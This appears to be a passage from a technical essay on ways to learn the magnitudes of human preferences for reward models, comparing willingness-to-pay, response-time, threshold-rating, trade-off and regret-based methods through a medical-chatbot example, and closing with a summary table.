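If the reward is meant to reflect patients' attitudes, patients have to answer some of the gambles. A few hundred of their choices could train a model, and others could test it, before it labels the remaining gambles. Until the model's predictions match patients' answers about as closely as patients match their own answers when asked again, its labels are better treated as a risk policy the developer chose by picking the model and writing the prompt.

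## Other ways to get magnitudes from labelers

Gambles take time to read, and probability weighting and loss aversion distort people's answers to them. Developers can also try to learn how much better one response is than another from payments, response times, ratings or other kinds of comparison. Each method relies on its own assumption to turn a judgement into a magnitude, and some of these assumptions suit a medical chatbot much better than others.

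### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers to pick the better of two responses and to state the most they would happily pay to get it instead of the other. Training then fit the difference in reward between the two responses to that amount. Suppose a labeler would pay $100 to turn advice to see a doctor (B) into a correct answer (A), and $900 to turn a dangerous error (C) into B. B's reward then lies 90% of the way from C's to A's. Payments also put all prompts on one scale, so an improvement to a limerick that is worth $1 counts for a hundredth as much as the step from B to A.

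Whitfill and Slocum's proof of their impossibility theorem shows why plain comparisons can't supply that common scale. The proof uses two models, each better than the other on one of two prompts, and two possible sets of preferences. The better response to each prompt is the same in both sets, but the sets differ on which prompt matters more. The recorded winners are therefore the same, so any algorithm that uses only the winners must pick the same model in both cases and will be wrong in one. The theorem covers labels without mistakes, so it doesn't rule out inferring magnitudes from error rates, as the Bradley–Terry model does. They also prove that training on payments picks the right model if the data cover every pair of responses to every prompt.

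That second proof assumes that each extra dollar matters equally, which is doubtful for large payments. Suppose a labeler has $1,000 to spend and values money logarithmically. She considers the step from C to B 24 times as large as the step from B to A, so B belongs at 0.96. If she would pay $95 for the smaller step, she would pay only about $909 for the larger one, because each dollar matters more to her as she has fewer left. Her payments put B at 0.91. A developer using them would conclude that the system that gives A 95% of the time should answer, although B belongs above 0.95. The payments compress the largest improvements, which a safety-minded developer most wants to measure.

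Nobody in the study paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which real and hypothetical payments differed little, but their labelers were pricing a stranger's conversation. They also divided each labeler's hypothetical payments by their standard deviation to make labelers comparable. This stops a rich labeler from dominating the data, but it would also shrink the payments of a labeler who judged mostly medical prompts.

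Five labelers gave more than 25,000 judgements and reported that stating a payment added roughly 6–10% to the time per comparison, which is little compared with the time a series of gambles would take. The amounts can look sensible. One labeler stated 6.34 for an explanation of data structures over a reply containing only a spreadsheet error code, while the amount for a slightly more formal account of the nuclear family was 0.13. Labelers agreed about 67% of the time on a small shared set, even though they earned bonuses for agreeing.

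A model trained on payments predicted held-out payments with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on the winners. So the payments contain a pattern that isn't in the winners. The result is weaker evidence that payments measure strength of preference, because only the first model was trained to predict them.

In another experiment, labelers judged responses to three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall, when the models differed only on those prompts. Across 401 cases, training on payments favoured the model the labeler preferred 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on winners. In the 48 cases where the two methods gave different results, the labeler liked the model favoured by payments at least as much as the other model 92% of the time, compared with 33% for the model favoured by winners. This is good evidence that payments help with trade-offs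 between prompts, at least when there are only three prompts.

The results from training a full chatbot were less clear. With the main settings, the model trained on payments favoured the better response in 51.6% of held-out pairs, against 51.1% for ordinary training. Weighting the pairs by payment widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%. Ordinary training did better on pairs that differed in style, 66.7% to 55.6%, as one would expect if payments shift effort towards more important improvements. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of wins against GPT-4, the scores were 5.9% and 3.8%. Whitfill and Slocum give no significance tests for these figures, and the results depended heavily on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, the unweighted figures were 65% for payments and 50% for ordinary training, and with a stronger one both were 34%.

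### Response times and agreement

Some labels come with clues to how strong the preference is, with no extra effort from the labeler. People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference, and labelers are more likely to agree when one response is much better. *ResponseRank* describes a way to use such clues without assuming how response time converts to reward.

The software first groups the comparisons, for instance by labeler, because some people are faster than others at everything. Within each group it ranks the comparisons from the strongest apparent preference to the weakest, and puts an artificial item with a strength of 0 at the bottom. Training then makes this ranking as probable as possible. For two comparisons in which the winner's reward exceeds the loser's by s₁ and s₂, the probability of the ranking is

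P = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1).

The second factor is the Bradley–Terry formula for the weaker preference. The first makes the model sensitive to preference strength. The ranking has a probability of 49% if s₁ is 2 and s₂ is 1, but only 22% if the values are swapped, so training pushes the reward difference for the quicker choice above that for the slower one.

A ranking of preference strengths doesn't give magnitudes directly. With only three responses, if C is 0 and A is 1, learning that the step from C to B is larger than the step from B to A shows only that B is above 0.5. With many responses, the rankings constrain the utilities more tightly, and under reasonable assumptions a complete set of rankings determines the utilities up to the choice of zero and unit.

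*ResponseRank* introduces the Pearson distance correlation to check whether a model has learned the distances. It measures how far apart the true utilities are in each pair of items and how far apart the model puts them, then correlates the two sets of distances. A score of 1 means the distances match perfectly up to scale, and 0 means the model has learned nothing about them. The measure ignores which item in a pair is better, so a developer also needs an ordinary accuracy score.

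A reward model can have a high distance correlation and still make an error that matters. Suppose B belongs at 0.96 on the scale from C to A. A reward model that puts B at 0.5 has a distance correlation of 0.53 over the three pairs of responses. One that puts B at 0.90 scores above 0.99, but it would still have the medical system answer when it should refer. Computing the distance correlation also requires true utilities, which only simulations provide.

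In simulations where labelers worked at different speeds, the method matched the Bradley–Terry model's performance with 61–83% of the data. It did much worse when the researchers shuffled the response times, so the gain came mainly from the times themselves. The researchers also trained reward models on real data from MultiPref, in which four people judged each pair of responses, and tested them on RewardBench 2, which measures how well such models pick the better response. Response times didn't help there, perhaps because they included time spent answering other questions and writing justifications. Using labelers' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" raised the score by 0.6 percentage points, which was not significant. Using agreement between the four labelers raised it by 3.0 points and matched the standard model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs.

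These gains are in predicting which option labelers prefer, and better accuracy doesn't show that a model has the size of the reward differences right. Measuring agreement also takes extra labeling, because each comparison needs several labels.

Xing points out that choices depend on attention as well as on the size of the gap, which is a reason to distrust both speed and agreement as measures of importance. Labelers will quickly agree that a response without a spelling mistake is better than the same response with one. They may take longer to compare two medical answers that differ in a drug dose, and still disagree. Ranking these comparisons by speed or agreement would train the reward model to treat the spelling as more important than the dose.

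Collecting more labels does not work well as a remedy. The information in a label about the difference scales with the square of attention, so halving attention roughly quadruples the labels needed just to find out which response is better. If labelers choose the better response 55% of the time, a majority vote needs about 270 labels to identify it with 95% reliability. At half the attention, it needs more than 1,000.

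A developer can't count on consistency checks to expose the problem either. In Xing's test of Chatbot Arena votes, the cycles that no single reward can explain made up only 4.2% of the variation, compared with the 2.5% that sampling error alone would produce on average. Pooling votes from different people and prompts could have caused the excess. Some distortions would produce no cycles. If labelers consistently prefer concise answers, a single reward can fit their choices perfectly, and conciseness will be counted as part of an answer's value.

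Response times may still help where more important differences are also easier to see. Xing analysed 31,854 judgements in which 25 people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The average response time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. A single choice carried only 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, while the response time carried 0.035 bits. That is still very little per judgement, and the participants didn't have to decide how much an angle mattered.

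### Ratings against fixed thresholds

A developer could have labelers score each response instead of comparing responses, but ordinary scores have no fixed unit. As Whitfill and Slocum point out, a response scored 5 out of 5 need not be five times as good as one scored 1.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* gets a unit from two fixed quality thresholds. A judge sorts each response into one of three classes: below the lower threshold, between the two, or above the upper one. The model assumes that judgements of a response vary around its average quality r along a normal curve with spread s. If z₁ and z₂ are the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to the shares of judgements above the lower threshold τ₁ and the upper threshold τ₂, then

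s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁.

The thresholds can be set at 0 and 1. If 97.7% of judgements place a response above the lower threshold and 84.1% place it above the upper one, z₁ is 2 and z₂ is 1, so the response has an average quality of 2 and a spread of 1. If another response is also placed above the lower threshold 97.7% of the time, but above the upper one only 2.3% of the time, its average quality is 0.5 and its spread is 0.25. Comparisons alone couldn't separate quality from spread. The thresholds also give different prompts a common scale, provided that judges apply them consistently across prompts, for example to both limericks and medical advice.

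The shape of the normal curve determines how far a response lies beyond the thresholds, and that shape is a weak basis for measuring how bad a disaster is. If every judge puts both a useless reply and a dangerous error in the lowest class, the ratings don't show how much worse the error is. A developer would have to add another threshold among the bad outcomes and would still have to define what the distance between thresholds means. The developer could do so by using gambles to measure the utility of an example response at each threshold.

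The researchers derived their threshold labels from the scores of an existing reward model or from language-model judges, so the method has not been tested on people's ratings. With labels from one of the judges, training on MultiPref gave 80.4% accuracy on the original RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for the Bradley–Terry model. On a second benchmark of human preferences, accuracy fell slightly, from 59.3% to 58.2%, although it rose with the other three training datasets. Half the threshold labels were nearly as useful as all of them, which reduces the cost of labeling. But the judges' labels also added new information about which responses were good, and that could explain much of the improvement even if the method measured distances no better.

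### Trade-offs between measured outcomes

Choices between guaranteed outcomes can reveal magnitudes without gambles when the outcomes have measurable parts. If a labeler accepts one more death on a waiting list in exchange for ten extra years of life for transplant patients, but refuses the exchange for five, she treats one death as equivalent to between five and ten of those years.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) used such trade-offs to find out what people want from the US system for allocating donor hearts. Participants compared two sets of results for the whole system. In one question, the second option raised the average gain per donor heart from 9.7 to 10.4 years of life and one-year survival on the waiting list from 53.5% to 67.4%. But fewer socio-economically disadvantaged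 patients received transplants, 57.2% instead of 62.6%. Participants could also answer that the options were too close to call.

The method assumes that utility is a weighted sum of six such results, each rescaled from 0 to 1. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and the software picks the next question to rule out many more. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if utility can be any function that rises with each result, the number of answers needed to find the best option for two people can grow exponentially with the number of results.

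The 26 people who finished needed an average of 39.8 comparisons, ranging from 17 to 74. The average weights were 0.37 for life-years, 0.28 for waiting-list survival, and 0.04 for the distance a heart travels. Moving 10% of the way up the life-years scale was therefore worth as much as moving 13% of the way up the survival scale. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of each person's answers to ten further questions, or 80.0% excluding answers that were too close to call. Language models that read participants' answers and written explanations did no better than the weighted sum.

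Zilberstein and colleagues then trained an allocation policy on the average weights. In a simulation based on 2019 data, it achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. The participants came from academic communities, so their weights may not match those of patients or the wider public. Still, the study shows that a few dozen comparisons between sure outcomes can be enough when the structure is right.

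That structure is harder to find in written answers. A dangerous error may cancel the value of everything else in a response, and a weighted sum of accuracy, clarity and tone can't express this. The approach would work better for comparing whole chatbots by the shares of patients who get A, B and C, because expected utility is itself a weighted sum of those shares. But choosing between 100 referrals and a mix of 95 correct answers and 5 dangerous errors is the same as the question about 100 patients, which doesn't measure how much risk the labeler would accept for one patient.

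### Judging decisions instead of results

Magnitudes can also come from an assumption about what labelers compare. Most training methods assume that a labeler judges a clip by the rewards in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that she judges how far the system's decisions fell short of the best available ones. The shortfall, or regret, of action a in state s is

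regret(s, a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a),

where V\*(s) is the expected return from acting as well as possible from s onwards, and Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking a first and then acting as well as possible. Since both are averages over what might happen, a choice between two clips becomes a choice between gambles.

Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that loses 10 half the time and otherwise wins some amount. A labeler who judges results ranks a win above the safe action and the safe action above a loss, whether the win is 9 or 11. A labeler who judges decisions prefers the safe action if the win is 9 and the risky action if it is 11, even in a clip where the risky action loses.

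People may find that last judgement very hard to make. Suppose a labeler values B at 0.90 and knows that the chatbot gives A 95% of the time when it answers. One conversation ends in a dangerous error that puts the patient in hospital, and another ends in a referral to a doctor. Answering was the better decision, so under the regret model she should prefer the conversation with the error. If she reacts to the harm instead, the fitted reward will make referring look better than she thinks it is.

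Even a perfect labeler would reveal less through regret comparisons than through a full set of gambles. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret determine which behaviour is best in the environment at hand, with or without random mistakes. Comparisons based on summed rewards don't guarantee this, even when they are error-free. But in the medical example, error-free regret comparisons show only whether B is worth more or less than 0.95, so a successor with a different error rate would need new labels.

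The human evidence comes from a game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid. Across 1,812 comparisons by 50 people, regret predicted choices better than summed rewards did, with an average prediction loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing would score 0.69. The regret model also produced near-optimal driving more often when it learned from small sets of these comparisons. The experiment supports the idea that people consider where a clip leads, but it did not test whether they overlook bad luck, because the van's moves involved no chance.

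The labeler's task stays as short as an ordinary comparison, but the developer's software also has to estimate the best possible behaviour for each reward function it considers. Knox and colleagues approximate this using policies worked out in advance, which is feasible on a small grid but not for a chatbot with countless possible replies.

### Choosing between the methods

Payments, ratings and sure trade-offs don't measure a labeler's attitude to risk. The labeler who pays $900 and $100 puts B at 0.90, but she may refuse to gamble on one patient unless the chance of a correct answer is at least 97%. If the developer wants a system that takes only the risks she would take, the labeling has to include questions about risk.

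Payments could place thousands of responses on one scale, and a few gambles about a handful of those responses may be enough to work out how to convert that scale into utilities.

| What the developer wants to know | Suitable method | Assumption that supplies the magnitudes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which prompts and improvements deserve priority | Willingness to pay | Each extra dollar matters equally | About 6–10% more time per comparison |
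| Which response is better, from fewer comparisons | Ranking comparisons by agreement or response time | Agreement or speed rises with strength of preference | Several labels per comparison, or clean timing data |
| Whether responses meet a common standard, and how much judges disagree | Ratings against two thresholds | Judgements follow a normal curve around fixed thresholds | A rating for some of the responses |
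| How to trade a few measurable results against each other | Sure comparisons of those results | Utility is a weighted sum | About 40 comparisons per person |
| Which behaviour is best in a small, well-understood environment | Comparisons fitted with the regret model | Labelers recognise good decisions and overlook luck | Heavy computation |
| Which risks people would accept for one patient or user | Gambles | Expected utility, after correcting for known distortions | Several harder questions per outcome |
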